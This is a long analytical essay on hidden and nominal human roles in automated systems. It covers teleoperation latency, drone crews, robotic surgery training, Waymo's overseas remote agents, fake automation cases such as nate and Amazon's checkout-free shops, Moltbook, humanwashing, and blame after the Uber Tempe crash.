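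Trautmannsheimer and her colleagues ran their own simulator study, in which 25 people drove through situations such as roadworks and a faulty railway crossing. Even with no added delay, about 413 ms passed between a turn of the wheel and its effect on the screen. The researchers added 100 or 300 ms to this. With the longer delay, drivers reversed their steering more often. They also had about 2.3 times as many crashes, but crashes were so rare that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 7.6. The researchers report faster heart rates, which they take as a sign of strain. But their results also list longer intervals between heartbeats, and a faster heart rate means shorter intervals, so this finding needs checking.

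The 413 ms baseline shows why thresholds from different studies are hard to compare. A delay of "300 ms" may be the total, or it may be added to the delay a system already has. The companies' figures are also hard to compare because they cover only one direction.

*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (Khalil and Kwon, 2026) isolates the effect of delay by replacing the human driver with a fixed steering program. The program tried to keep a simulated car in its lane at about 30 km/h, using delayed camera images. It completed all 30 runs with no added delay, 93% with 75 ms, half with 150 ms and 37% with 225 ms. At the longest camera delay, also delaying the steering commands by 100 ms reduced the completion rate to 10%. Khalil and Kwon place the collapse between 150 and 225 ms, though half the runs had already failed at 150 ms.

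A person might do better than this program by anticipating a bend or slowing down. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), participants steering a mobile robot first slowed down significantly when the delay rose from 200 to 300 ms. They gave up speed for more precise control, but their accuracy still got worse as the delay increased.

A faster network can't remove all the delay. In a driving test over a 5G phone network, *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) found that the car could take up to 750 ms to carry out a steering command, largely because of its own steering system, and considered the set-up safe below 20 km/h. At that speed, the car travels about four metres in 750 ms. Tesla's 10 mph (about 16 km/h) cap also shortens the distance a car covers before the operator can correct a mistake.

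### What a remote driver cannot feel

Someone in a car can feel it slip, tilt or touch a kerb, but a remote driver has to work this out from video. *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024) argues that transmission delay and reduced awareness of the surroundings together create a high workload, which makes errors and accidents more likely.

Better pictures help to some extent. Phone networks often can't carry high-quality video, so the system compresses it and loses detail. In the study by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, drivers with 300 ms of added delay and a moderately compressed picture kept to nearly the same speed as under the best conditions. When the picture was heavily compressed, the researchers could no longer show that the speeds were equivalent. They also describe an earlier experiment in which people complained about the picture before their reactions became measurably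 slower. An operator's complaint about poor video may therefore be a useful early warning, even while measured performance is still normal.

People can apparently learn to make up for some of what they lose by driving from a distance. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analysed remote driving on city streets in Las Vegas, with safety drivers in the cars who could step in. Safety-related events, such as braking late for traffic signs, were most frequent in a remote driver's first 200 kilometres. With experience, drivers braked, accelerated and steered less harshly. But new drivers inside cars also improve with practice, so the study doesn't show how much of the early difficulty came from distance. Operators who drive remotely only in emergencies, and at walking pace, could take years to cover 200 kilometres.

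### Drone crews

The US Air Force has traditionally flown its large drones from two places. A crew near the runway handles take-off and landing over a direct radio link. Once the drone is in the air, a second crew at a home base, often in the United States, takes over and flies it by satellite. The satellite link can add a second or more of delay, which is tolerable while the drone circles at high altitude but dangerous when it is about to land.

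A crew at the home base typically has a pilot and a sensor operator, who controls the cameras. Filling one seat for all 168 hours of a week takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so one continuous patrol needs at least eight or nine people for these two seats. Including launch crews, mechanics and the analysts who study the video, a Predator patrol took about 170 people, according to US Air Force figures from around 2011.

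In the best-known comparison, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber studied 709 drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who served in the US Air Force from 2003 to 2011. Psychiatric News' *Pilots Show Similar Mental Health Outcomes* (2013) reports that the two groups had similar rates of 12 mental health outcomes, after adjustment for other differences between them. Both groups had lower rates than people in other Air Force jobs. These results don't support the assumption that people who fight from thousands of miles away are emotionally detached from what they do.

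Otto's explanation, in Truthdig's *Stress Disorders and Drone Pilots*, is that drone pilots see more. They may watch the same piece of ground for days and "witness the carnage", while a pilot overhead leaves as soon as possible. The camera may also give drone pilots a closer view of the people below than a fast-jet pilot ever gets. So distance removes the physical danger but can increase what a person has to watch.

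The study also doesn't support the popular opposite claim, that drone pilots suffer more than other pilots. But it relied on diagnoses, and pilots have a reason to hide symptoms that could ground them. It also left out the sensor operators, who watch the same video. Kieffer and Stahlman extended the comparison to 2019 and added the rest of the crew in *Mental Health Disorders, Behavioral Health Problems, Fatigue and Sleep Outcomes*, but they still described the information on these groups as limited.

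How much distance appears to protect drone operators depends on whom they are compared with. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 8.2% of US Army drone operators developed post-traumatic stress disorder within 24 months, and contrasts this with typical rates of 10–18% among deployed combat troops. This suggests that distance offers some protection compared with fighting on the ground. But the two figures don't come from a matched comparison, and doctors may miss cases among drone operators because the usual definition of the disorder emphasises a direct threat to life. The paper also reports more guilt and distress among operators who carry out strikes than among those who only watch, so an average for all drone operators can hide a large difference.

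For *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress*, Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016) gave questionnaires in Israel to 41 drone operators, most of whom had seen battlefield scenes on their screens. Their average scores for depression and anxiety were below the level that would suggest a diagnosis. That is reassuring about the typical operator, but an average from 41 people is weak evidence about the few who may be badly affected.

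Distance also changes whom crews are with after a shift. Pilots who deploy to a war zone live with others who have been through the same day. Drone crews tend to work at bases in the United States and go home when they finish, according to UAS Vision's *UAS Pilots Have Same Mental Health Rates as Jet Pilots*. Going home may be a comfort, but it can also mean watching a strike in the afternoon and having dinner with one's children an hour later. *Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators*, a British study, lists this blurring of military and civilian life among the suspected causes of stress, along with long hours and disturbing images. It also notes that robust research is scarce and mostly American. Researchers don't seem to have separated the effect of going home from the effects of the work itself. They could study this by comparing crews who do the same job from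 a home base and from a deployed one.

### The surgeon who no longer needs help

Moving a person only a few metres can change how colleagues work together. In open surgery, the surgeon needs someone to hold back tissue and keep the area clear. A trainee usually does this, watching from close by and taking on more of the operation as her skills improve. In robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console away from the patient and controls several instruments, so he can do much of the holding and clearing alone.

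Matt Beane, a researcher at UC Santa Barbara, studied the consequences in *Shadow Learning* (2018). He observed open and robotic surgery at five US hospitals over two years and interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 more. In his IEEE Spectrum article, *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022), he reported observing 94 operations lasting a total of 478 hours.

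Approved ways of training worked well in open surgery, but robotic surgery left trainees with little to do. Beane, quoted by UC Santa Barbara, says they got "ten to twenty times less practice". InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery* reports that they sometimes had only five or ten minutes at the controls. The operations Beane observed lasted about five hours on average, so ten minutes would be about 3% of an average operation.

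A minority of surgical trainees learned robotic surgery anyway. Some specialised in it at the expense of their other training, some spent their spare time using simulators and watching videos, and others operated with little supervision, at the edge of their abilities. These practices, which Beane calls "shadow learning", preserved some skills. But operating with little supervision may have put patients at risk, and a surgeon who specialises too early may be less able to continue by hand if the robot fails.

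Beane estimates that at most one in five trainees at leading hospitals were succeeding at robotic surgery. This is an experienced observer's judgement, not a skills test result, and his study didn't measure whether patients later fared worse. But the mechanism is convincing, and it doesn't depend on the machine making mistakes. Trainees used to learn because surgeons needed their help to operate. Once surgeons could operate without them, hospitals had to provide the teaching deliberately, and giving a trainee half an hour at the controls may make the operation longer. This can produce what Bainbridge worried about, a generation of operators who never learned to work by hand.

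Remote driving could have a similar problem. A new employee can learn a lot by sitting next to an experienced driver, but when an agent handles a request alone on a screen, others have little chance to learn from it. Companies can restore some of that learning by having trainees shadow experienced staff, as Waymo and Aurora say they do.

### A robot on the night round

In the hospital cases above, the surgeon stayed in the room, but a doctor responsible for an intensive-care unit at night may be somewhere else. The trial registry MedPath describes a surgical unit where the senior doctor, a trainee doctor and a nurse visited each bed together every morning. The senior doctor was there from about 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. and consulted remotely at night.

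In *What Difference Does a Robot Make?*, Beane and Orlikowski (2015) studied night rounds in a unit like this one. The staff often disagreed about how their very sick patients were doing and used the round to settle on a plan. On some nights, the distant doctor took part through a telepresence robot with a camera and screen, which let the doctor look around and talk to people at the bedside.

The robot made good coordination better and bad coordination worse, depending on how far from the bedside the staff had prepared for the round. If a trainee has just examined the patient and talked to the nurse, they can both properly discuss what the senior doctor notices through the camera with him or her. If the trainee has mostly read the records at a desk, the same view may expose what she doesn't know, and the discussion may turn into a dispute or an interrogation. This is only one plausible explanation,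 but it suggests that a hospital buying a robot should also decide who visits the patient before the round.

In a related study, *Does Robotic Telerounding Enhance Nurse-Physician Collaboration Satisfaction About Care Decisions?*, Bettinelli, Lei and colleagues (2015) found that nurses rated their collaboration with doctors about as highly when the doctor used a telephone as when the doctor used the robot. The robot may have improved some rounds and spoiled others, so that the effects cancelled out in the average, or it may have mattered less than the researchers on the ward thought. To find out, a study would need to record how staff prepared as well as which device they used.

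*Being there* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that remote care now affects up to a third of US intensive-care beds. Chatterjee, an intensive-care doctor, argues that only a doctor in the room can recognise subtle changes in a patient. He describes Conor Hylton, a 26-year-old who died overnight in a Connecticut hospital while the doctor managing his care was outside the building. Hylton's family learned only after his death that the doctor had not been there.

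We can't tell from one death whether a doctor at the bedside would have saved him. What the hospital would have done without remote care also matters. A remote specialist may be worse than one in the room and still better than a tired generalist with nobody to call. Chatterjee's argument is strongest when a hospital uses remote care to replace a doctor who would otherwise have been there.

### Waymo's agents in the Philippines

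Waymo runs four remote assistance centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they handle the simpler requests. A US team handles collisions and talks to the police.

Waymo says it uses centres around the world to provide cover day and night. The Philippines is 15 hours ahead of Arizona, so an agent there can respond to a car in Phoenix at 2 a.m., when it is 5 p.m. in the Philippines. That could reduce errors from tiredness. But Waymo also lists a shift from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. without saying where people work it, so some may still work nights. Having several centres also lets the others take over if one loses power.

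Lower wages are an obvious further reason, though Waymo doesn't mention them. CleanTechnica's *Waymo's Remote Operations Strategy Highlights Why the Philippines is a Critical Hub* argues that wages mattered less to the choice than the country's data protection law, several undersea cables and skilled outsourcing workforce. The article relies on anonymous sources and an industry association with an interest in promoting the country, so it is weak evidence of Waymo's motives.

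A rough calculation gives it some support, however. Keeping 35 agents on duty at all hours takes at least 147 full-time staff. If each cost $30,000 a year less than an American, Waymo would save about $4.4 million a year, which is tiny compared with the $2.05 billion its division of Alphabet lost in a single quarter. With 20,000 cars and the same staffing ratio, the saving would be nearly $30 million a year. The $30,000 is only an assumption, but cost alone seems a poor reason to accept so much political trouble while the fleet is small.

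Much of the trouble with distance concerns licences. Waymo requires its Philippine agents to have a clean driving record and a Philippine licence, and it trains them on local US road rules. Markey's office objects that a foreign licence is no substitute for passing a US driving test. At the other companies, all remote staff have US licences, except a few at Motional who can't get one because of a disability.

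A US licence is some evidence that a person knows the rules, but not that she can interpret a video correctly. The agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus was in Michigan. One error doesn't show which country's agents are more accurate. Waymo already measures how often each agent is correct, so it could help settle the question by publishing each centre's error rates for the same kinds of request. If the Philippine agents were as accurate as the American ones, the licence would matter much less.

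Markey also worries about security. In a letter quoted in MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026), he warns that hostile actors might physically take over an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". That overstates what Waymo's agents can do, because they can't steer. But an intruder could give false answers that a car can't check, or give no answers and leave cars standing in the street. Someone could attack a centre in Arizona too, although US authorities could respond there more easily. Waymo says it encrypts its connections, limits agents to the tools they have qualified to use, and can move work to another centre.

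Accountability is harder to arrange across a border. Outside contractors oversee the Philippine agents, with direct supervision from Waymo. A US investigator who wants to interview an agent or inspect the workplace may need the cooperation of the contractor and another government. CleanTechnica says its sources identified the contractor, but it doesn't publish the name. Waymo could help by agreeing in advance to give regulators access to the centres, the staff and their records.

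Waymo has said more about how it controls the agents than about how it treats them. It told Markey that they need upper-intermediate English and must retrain every six months. Every three months, it randomly tests 45% of all its remote agents for drugs and alcohol. An agent who makes a mistake immediately loses her certification and can't return to live work until she has retrained. This may protect passengers, but it also gives her a reason not to report an error that nobody has noticed, especially if she loses pay while retraining. Waymo says agents can log out for a break when tired, and that it monitors their mental health.

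Aurora's remote assistants all work in the United States. The company says they are employees who can receive bonuses, company shares and benefits. But they work 12-hour shifts, so a job in the United States isn't better in every respect. Neither company told Markey what it pays these workers. There is no public information about how long the Philippine agents' contracts last, how many agents leave, or whether they are paid while they retrain.

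## Concealed human work and human presence in name only

Passengers never see Waymo's agents in the Philippines, but Waymo admits that they exist and has told a senator what they do. Like a metro mechanic's work, theirs can go unnoticed without anyone lying about it.

Concealed human work involves a lie, because people do a job that somebody presents to customers or investors as a machine's work. The opposite deception happens when a company advertises a person's involvement to make its machine seem safer, although that person lacks the time, information or authority to change the results.

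The clearest case of concealed human work is the Turk, a chess-playing machine that Wolfgang von Kempelen, an official at the Habsburg court in Vienna, presented in 1770. A life-sized figure in Turkish dress sat at a cabinet and played chess, usually winning. Before a game, Kempelen opened the cabinet's doors to show the clockwork inside. A strong chess player hid in the cabinet on a sliding seat and moved out of sight as each door opened. The player chose every move, following the game using magnets under the board and working the figure's arm with levers. Kempelen had designed the cabinet to mislead the audience about who was choosing the moves.

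### Trainers, verifiers and imitators

Most of the people behind AI products have less in common with the man in the cabinet. In *The Trainer, the Verifier, the Imitator* (2020), Paola Tubaro, Antonio Casilli and Marion Coville divide them by what they do for the machine. A trainer, such as a labeller, prepares the examples it learns from. A verifier checks its output, for example by listening to a recording to see whether a voice assistant understood it. An imitator does the job the machine is supposed to do.

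Suppose a company says that its software transcribed a customer's recording. The claim is false if a person typed the transcript. It is still true if people trained the software, because they finished before the recording existed, just as a pupil's exam answers are her own even though someone taught her. It is also still true if someone checks the transcript a week later, because the customer already has it by then.

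The boundary between verifier and imitator depends on timing. A verifier who corrects a transcript before the customer receives it has done part of the job, so for that transcript she is partly an imitator. The wording of the company's claim also matters. If people type 2% of the transcripts, the company can truthfully call the service "98% automated" but not "fully automated". A claim that the software learned without human help can also be false if people trained it, but that claim is about how the software learned, not who does the work now.

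### Nate

Albert Saniger founded nate in 2018 to let online shoppers skip the checkout process. After one tap, the app was supposed to choose the right size, fill in the address and pay. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued him.

The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app nate, raised over $42 million by misleading investors about the app's use of AI. He told one investor that an order took ten seconds on average. Another asked how often a human had to step in, and in February 2020 he answered that automation succeeded in 93% to 97% of cases, and in over 99% on the sites that mattered most. According to the SEC, people were placing virtually all the orders by hand at the time. In June 2021, the month nate closed a funding round of about $34 million,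 an employee told him that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

The alleged deception would have taken a lot of organising. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes hundreds of "purchasing assistants" in a Philippine call centre. It says that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and called the data a trade secret. The SEC says that engineers stood by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through, and that Saniger gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors so that workers would complete those people's orders promptly.

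In autumn 2021, nate began completing a significant share of its orders with bots, simple programs that work only on websites they have been trained on. Its claim of automation was now partly true, but its claim about AI was still false. The difference mattered to investors because a bot can fail whenever a shop redesigns its website, as Saniger had pointed out in his sales pitch.

Saniger pleaded not guilty. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's briefing from June, describes his alleged response to a 2022 news article that questioned nate's technology. He allegedly said that nate relied on "humans-in-the-loop" only for payment risks, labelling, training, and completing purchases in certain "edge cases". By that account, his workers were mostly trainers and verifiers, and only occasionally imitators. The government says that workers completed nearly every purchase. Both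 accounts have people completing some purchases, so much depends on how many. In June the criminal case was still at an early stage, with a conference scheduled for 5 November 2026.

### Amazon's checkout-free shops

In shops that use Amazon's Just Walk Out system, customers take what they want and leave. The system uses cameras and shelf sensors to identify who took what, and customers get a receipt afterwards. Retail Insight Network quotes a reporter from The Information, a technology news site, as saying that in mid-May 2022 the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales. Amazon's internal target was 20 to 50. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* reports that more than 1,000 remote staff labelled video for training and reviewed cases in which the system had failed.

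Amazon denied that the system relied on people watching remotely. It said its staff label data to improve the software, as is common in AI, and "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts".

Both accounts could be accurate, because reviewing a recording isn't the same as watching live video. A reviewer might be checking a finished receipt to improve the software, which is verification, or deciding what the customer owes, which is imitation. The figure of 700 doesn't distinguish between these. It also doesn't mean that people reviewed 70% of sales, because one complicated sale could need several reviews. Amazon told reporters that staff also validated a small minority of visits when the software was unsure, but it didn't say how small.

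The evidence suggests that the system needed far more human help in 2022 than Amazon had planned, but it doesn't support the popular story that people in India were secretly acting as the cashiers. To settle the dispute, Amazon would have to publish the share of receipts that a person decided or changed before the customer was charged.

### Robots with an operator out of sight

A humanoid robot can mislead an audience as easily as the Turk did, because people who see a body move assume it is controlling itself. At a Tesla event near Los Angeles in October 2024, the company's Optimus robots mingled with guests, served drinks and chatted. Bloomberg reported that the robots could walk without outside control but that people operated some of their other functions remotely. When a guest asked about this, the voice coming from one robot said that a human was assisting. The presentation on stage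 had not mentioned human assistance.

The robotics company 1X was more open when it began taking orders for its $20,000 home robot, NEO, in October 2025. It told buyers that they could schedule an employee to operate the robot remotely for chores it had not learned. Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal*, who tried NEO before the launch, did not see it do any chores autonomously. 1X said that owners would have to approve each session and could blur people in the picture or put rooms off limits. An operator who loads the dishwasher is an imitator, and she is also a trainer because recordings of the session help the robot learn to do the chore alone. Her work isn't concealed from the buyer, though guests may not know about it.

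A video of a robot folding laundry is little help to someone choosing a robot in late 2026, because the same movements could come from software or from a person in a headset. A buyer needs to know what share of chores the robot finishes with no operator connected, in homes the company didn't choose.

A claim of autonomy can be true even when people are hidden nearby. Cheon and Shin found that the operators who followed delivery robots around Seoul carried controllers and wore casual clothes and face masks to blend in. They hid in nearby buildings while customers collected their orders, and came out only if someone was struggling. In the mornings they drove the robots manually to their waiting places. Cheon and Shin call this "staged autonomy". But if an operator followed a robot all day without touching the controller, the robot would be making its deliveries on its own. The customer would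 be wrong mainly about the cost, because a robot that needs a person to follow it saves no wages.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Security researchers later found that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, and journalists found that a person could post as any of them. Before these findings, and within days of the site's opening, the agents had seemed to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and writing manifestos against humanity. Many people had taken this as a sign of what AI agents do when left alone.

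*When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. These people direct the agent, but it can still write its own posts. Someone who tells an agent to post a manifesto now is making that decision for it. Only a person who writes the manifesto and publishes it under the agent's name is imitating the agent.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to measure human influence from the timing of posts. The software behind most of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, while people can interrupt at any time. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the times between posts by their average, so a perfectly regular account scores 0. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. By this measure, 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts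 with at least five posts looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced.

Another 46,094 accounts, or 82% of the total, had posted too little to classify. Li therefore identified fewer than 3% of all accounts as autonomous and fewer than 10% as human-influenced.

No one had a list of which posts people had prompted, so Li's main check relied on a shutdown of the site, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. But the paper says in one place that human-influenced accounts returned first and in another that autonomous accounts did. It also gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, though the start and end times it lists are nearly 68 hours apart.

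The shutdown could also have distorted the scores. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, except for one 48-hour gap among 20 intervals, would score about 1.5 and count as human-influenced unless the calculation left out the gap. When Li looked only at 7–10 February, after the site had reopened, 39.3% of the active accounts that could be classified appeared autonomous. Li attributes this partly to accounts looking more regular over short periods. Either way, the headline figure depends heavily on the period chosen.

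*Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that very regular posting indicates automation, but argues that irregular posting is much weaker evidence of a person. An agent might post off schedule because another agent mentioned it or because its owner's laptop had shut down. It can also wake on schedule and decide not to post.

*Form Without Function* (2026) found that when a post received any comments, the first typically came within 55 seconds, and in a tenth of cases within about six. Six seconds is too short for a person to read a post and type a reply, but a person may still have set up the program to flood the site. Li found that four accounts, probably under common control, had produced nearly a third of the comments in the early data.

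Li also looked for the origins of six themes that had made headlines and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, people staged the post that seemed to urge agents to invent a secret language. Both are good reasons to distrust the most famous posts. Some of Li's evidence is weaker. For example, Li suggests that the religion's absurd humour points to a human writer, but language models can easily write that way too.

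*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which collected over two million posts, concludes that researchers can't tell whether a given agent is autonomous, because Moltbook doesn't verify it. People certainly faked some of the activity, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. Meta still bought the site in March and said that Moltbook would open "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses" (Fortune, 2026), which may be true whether people or agents wrote the manifestos.

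### How outsiders can find hidden people

Edgar Allan Poe saw the Turk in Richmond, Virginia, and argued in an 1836 essay that a man was inside it. Some of his reasons were poor, such as his claim that a real machine would win every game. A better one was that nobody ever saw William Schlumberger, an assistant to the Turk's owner, during a performance, and that the performances stopped when Schlumberger fell ill.

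When illness or an outage keeps workers away, it accidentally tests whether a system can run without them. PhilSTAR Life's *Tech CEO charged with fraud* (2025) quotes the nate indictment's account of a natural disaster in the Philippines that created a backlog of purchases in October 2021. Saniger then had an employee set up a second call centre, in Romania. If the Philippine workers had only been training the software, purchases would have continued without them. An outage is therefore especially useful for distinguishing workers who imitate software from those who train it, provided that it didn't also cut off the computers running the software. A backup centre makes the test less useful, because the next disaster may cause no visible delay.

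Response times are easier to collect. If an order takes several minutes when the company claims ten seconds, people may be doing the work, though slow software could also explain the delay. An investor could learn more by placing one order and then fifty at once. If the wait rises from two minutes to an hour, the orders are probably queuing for people, because a company can usually add computers faster than staff. The orders should come from accounts that the company can't connect with the investor, since it might otherwise put them on a VIP list.

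Working hours can also leave a pattern in a service's speed. If a service slows down every day at lunchtime in Manila, some of its workers are probably there. Demand also varies through the day, so outsiders would have to compare hours with similar demand. A company with staff on duty around the clock may show hardly any pattern.

Job advertisements, contractors' invoices and company filings can show how many people a company employs. Presto, a US company, sold AI that took orders at drive-through restaurants, and PhilSTAR Life reports that workers in the Philippines helped complete over 70% of those orders. Reporters learned of the human role from Presto's own filings. But a headcount alone doesn't show what people do, as the dispute over Amazon's staff illustrates. Changes in the headcount can help show this. If a company needs twice as many workers whenever its sales double, they are probably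 handling the sales. It may not need more trainers as sales grow, because the software they improve can serve any number of customers.

A strange failure may also reveal a human operator. In a video from a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025, an Optimus robot raised its hands to its head and fell over backwards. Many viewers concluded that its operator had just taken off a headset. They may have been right, but only the company's control records could confirm it.

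### The case for disclosure

Investors need to know about human work because it affects costs. If every purchase takes a worker five minutes, a million purchases take over 80,000 hours, and growth alone won't reduce the time per purchase. Customers need to know because the hidden worker might see their address or the inside of their bedroom. Workers benefit from disclosure too, because it is hard to complain publicly about a job that your employer says a machine does.

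Companies often reply that the figures are trade secrets, as Waymo did about how often its cars get help. Competitors could learn something from such figures, but Saniger allegedly gave the same reason for hiding an automation rate of zero, and outsiders can't tell when the reason is honest. A company can protect its secrets by showing the figures to a regulator, auditor or investor who agrees to keep them confidential.

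They also say that figures mislead without context. Amazon's figure of 700 reviews per 1,000 sales supports this objection, since many readers took it to mean that people had handled 70% of the sales. But Amazon has the missing context and could publish it. A company could report the share of jobs in which a person supplied or changed the result before the customer received it, and count labelling separately. This would be much harder to misread than a total number of reviews.

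Designers sometimes run a "Wizard of Oz" test, in which a person plays the part of unfinished software, to find out whether anyone wants the product. This is a sensible way to avoid building something useless, and a brief trial does little harm if the users don't share anything private. It becomes deceptive when a start-up uses the trial to persuade investors that the software already works.

### Humanwashing

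A company that conceals its workers wants to look more automated than it is. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes companies and commentators with the opposite incentive, who promise a "human in the loop" to make an AI decision system seem safe but don't say what that person does. Wilson and colleagues named the practice after greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how much it does for the environment.

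They think the metaphor of a loop is part of the problem. In a remotely controlled robot, information travels in a real loop, from the sensors to a person and back to the motors as instructions. In a typical decision system, information comes from many places and the decision doesn't normally go back to them. In everyday speech, a colleague who keeps you "in the loop" tells you what is happening but doesn't expect you to do anything. So a company can use the phrase to suggest that an employee has control when the employee merely receives information.

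Wilson and colleagues also argue that companies can benefit legally from vague claims of human involvement. Some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". A company that adds a person to the process may therefore avoid having to honor those rights, even if the person has little influence on the decisions.

The paper makes a good case that the phrase is too vague to reassure anyone, but its argument that the metaphor is to blame is less convincing. Baum and Laux's definition requires no return path and works well for decision systems, although it also covers someone who signs everything without reading it.

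The paper also doesn't show how common humanwashing is, since it has no data of its own and doesn't examine a particular product. Its evidence that human involvement often fails to help comes from earlier work, including a review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred experiments. In those experiments, people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. Combining them tended to reduce performance when the AI was better and improve it when the person was. From this, Wilson and colleagues infer that better models may lead to worse outcomes.

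This doesn't follow. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time and an AI 70%, and together they reach 85%. The AI then improves to 95%, but the person sometimes overrules it wrongly, so together they reach 90%. They now do worse than the AI alone but better than they did before. Average accuracy also may not show whether the person catches rare, serious errors, which may be why she is there. Whether legally required overseers improve decisions is a separate question.

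Wilson and colleagues end with practical questions. Does the person help train the system or take part in its decisions? If the person takes part in decisions, what effect does the person have, and what is the evidence? They conclude that a person with no evident effect is probably there for humanwashing. That conclusion goes too far when nobody has looked for an effect, but companies that advertise human oversight should be able to answer these questions.

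The removal test can give the wrong answer here. Suppose a bank requires an employee to sign every loan refusal that its software proposes. If she leaves, the refusals stop, so she seems essential. A better test is to compare her decisions with signing every refusal automatically. The bank could add some clearly mistaken refusals to the ones she reviews and count how many she rejects. If she signs them all, customers would get the same decisions with automatic signing.

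## Who is held responsible

The bank employee who signs every loan refusal may have no effect on the refusals, but the bank can blame her if one turns out to be unlawful. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names people in this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. It argues that the operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology but harms the operator.

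### What the claim requires

In a moral crumple zone, people blame an operator for what a system did, even though the operator had little control over it. Elish means more than ordinary scapegoating, because treating the operator as the faulty component also preserves the technology's reputation for being faultless.

One of her main cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators made it worse by shutting off backup pumps, and within two weeks a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe.

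The rules for certifying autopilots can have a similar effect. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it does so and the aircraft still crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

Elish doesn't think moral crumple zones form after every accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, while indicating to the technician that it had not delivered the dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. The public didn't hear about the overdoses until nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mostly right after a well-publicised accident that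 the operator seems to have been able to prevent.

To test the claim in a particular case, we can estimate control and blame separately. We can estimate control by asking how much time and information an attentive person would have had, and who else could have prevented the accident earlier. We can estimate blame from headlines, criminal charges, verdicts and payments. The claim holds if the operator's share of the blame is much larger than their share of the control. It doesn't hold if the operator had most of the control, or if the other people who had control were also blamed. We should estimate control first, because someone who already knows the verdict may adjust the estimate to fit it.

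Blame can also shift over time. Early American coverage of Air France 447, Elish's other main case, focused on the pilots, but seventeen years after the crash a French court convicted Airbus and Air France. The conviction doesn't contradict her claim, which is about the immediate aftermath.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary.

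NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept changing its classification of her and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it couldn't predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false, and then not to brake hard if it was too late to avoid a crash.

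Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds straight. A television show was streaming on her phone throughout. Her lawyers said she had been reading work messages on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

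*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. Two to four seconds is short but not instant. Keeping watch was probably harder than reacting in that time, since people are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and Vasquez had already completed this route 73 times with the software driving.

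Uber had made the operator's attention more important by removing other safeguards. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the staff in each test car from two to one, and the remaining person also had to record unusual events on a tablet. It had also set Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

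Uber also had reason to expect drivers to use their phones. Supervisors rarely checked video from the driver-facing cameras, but they caught 18 people breaking the phone policy in the roughly ten months before the crash. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos. When testing resumed nine months after the crash, Uber had put a second person back in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and installed an alarm for inattentive drivers. It could presumably have done much of this before the crash.

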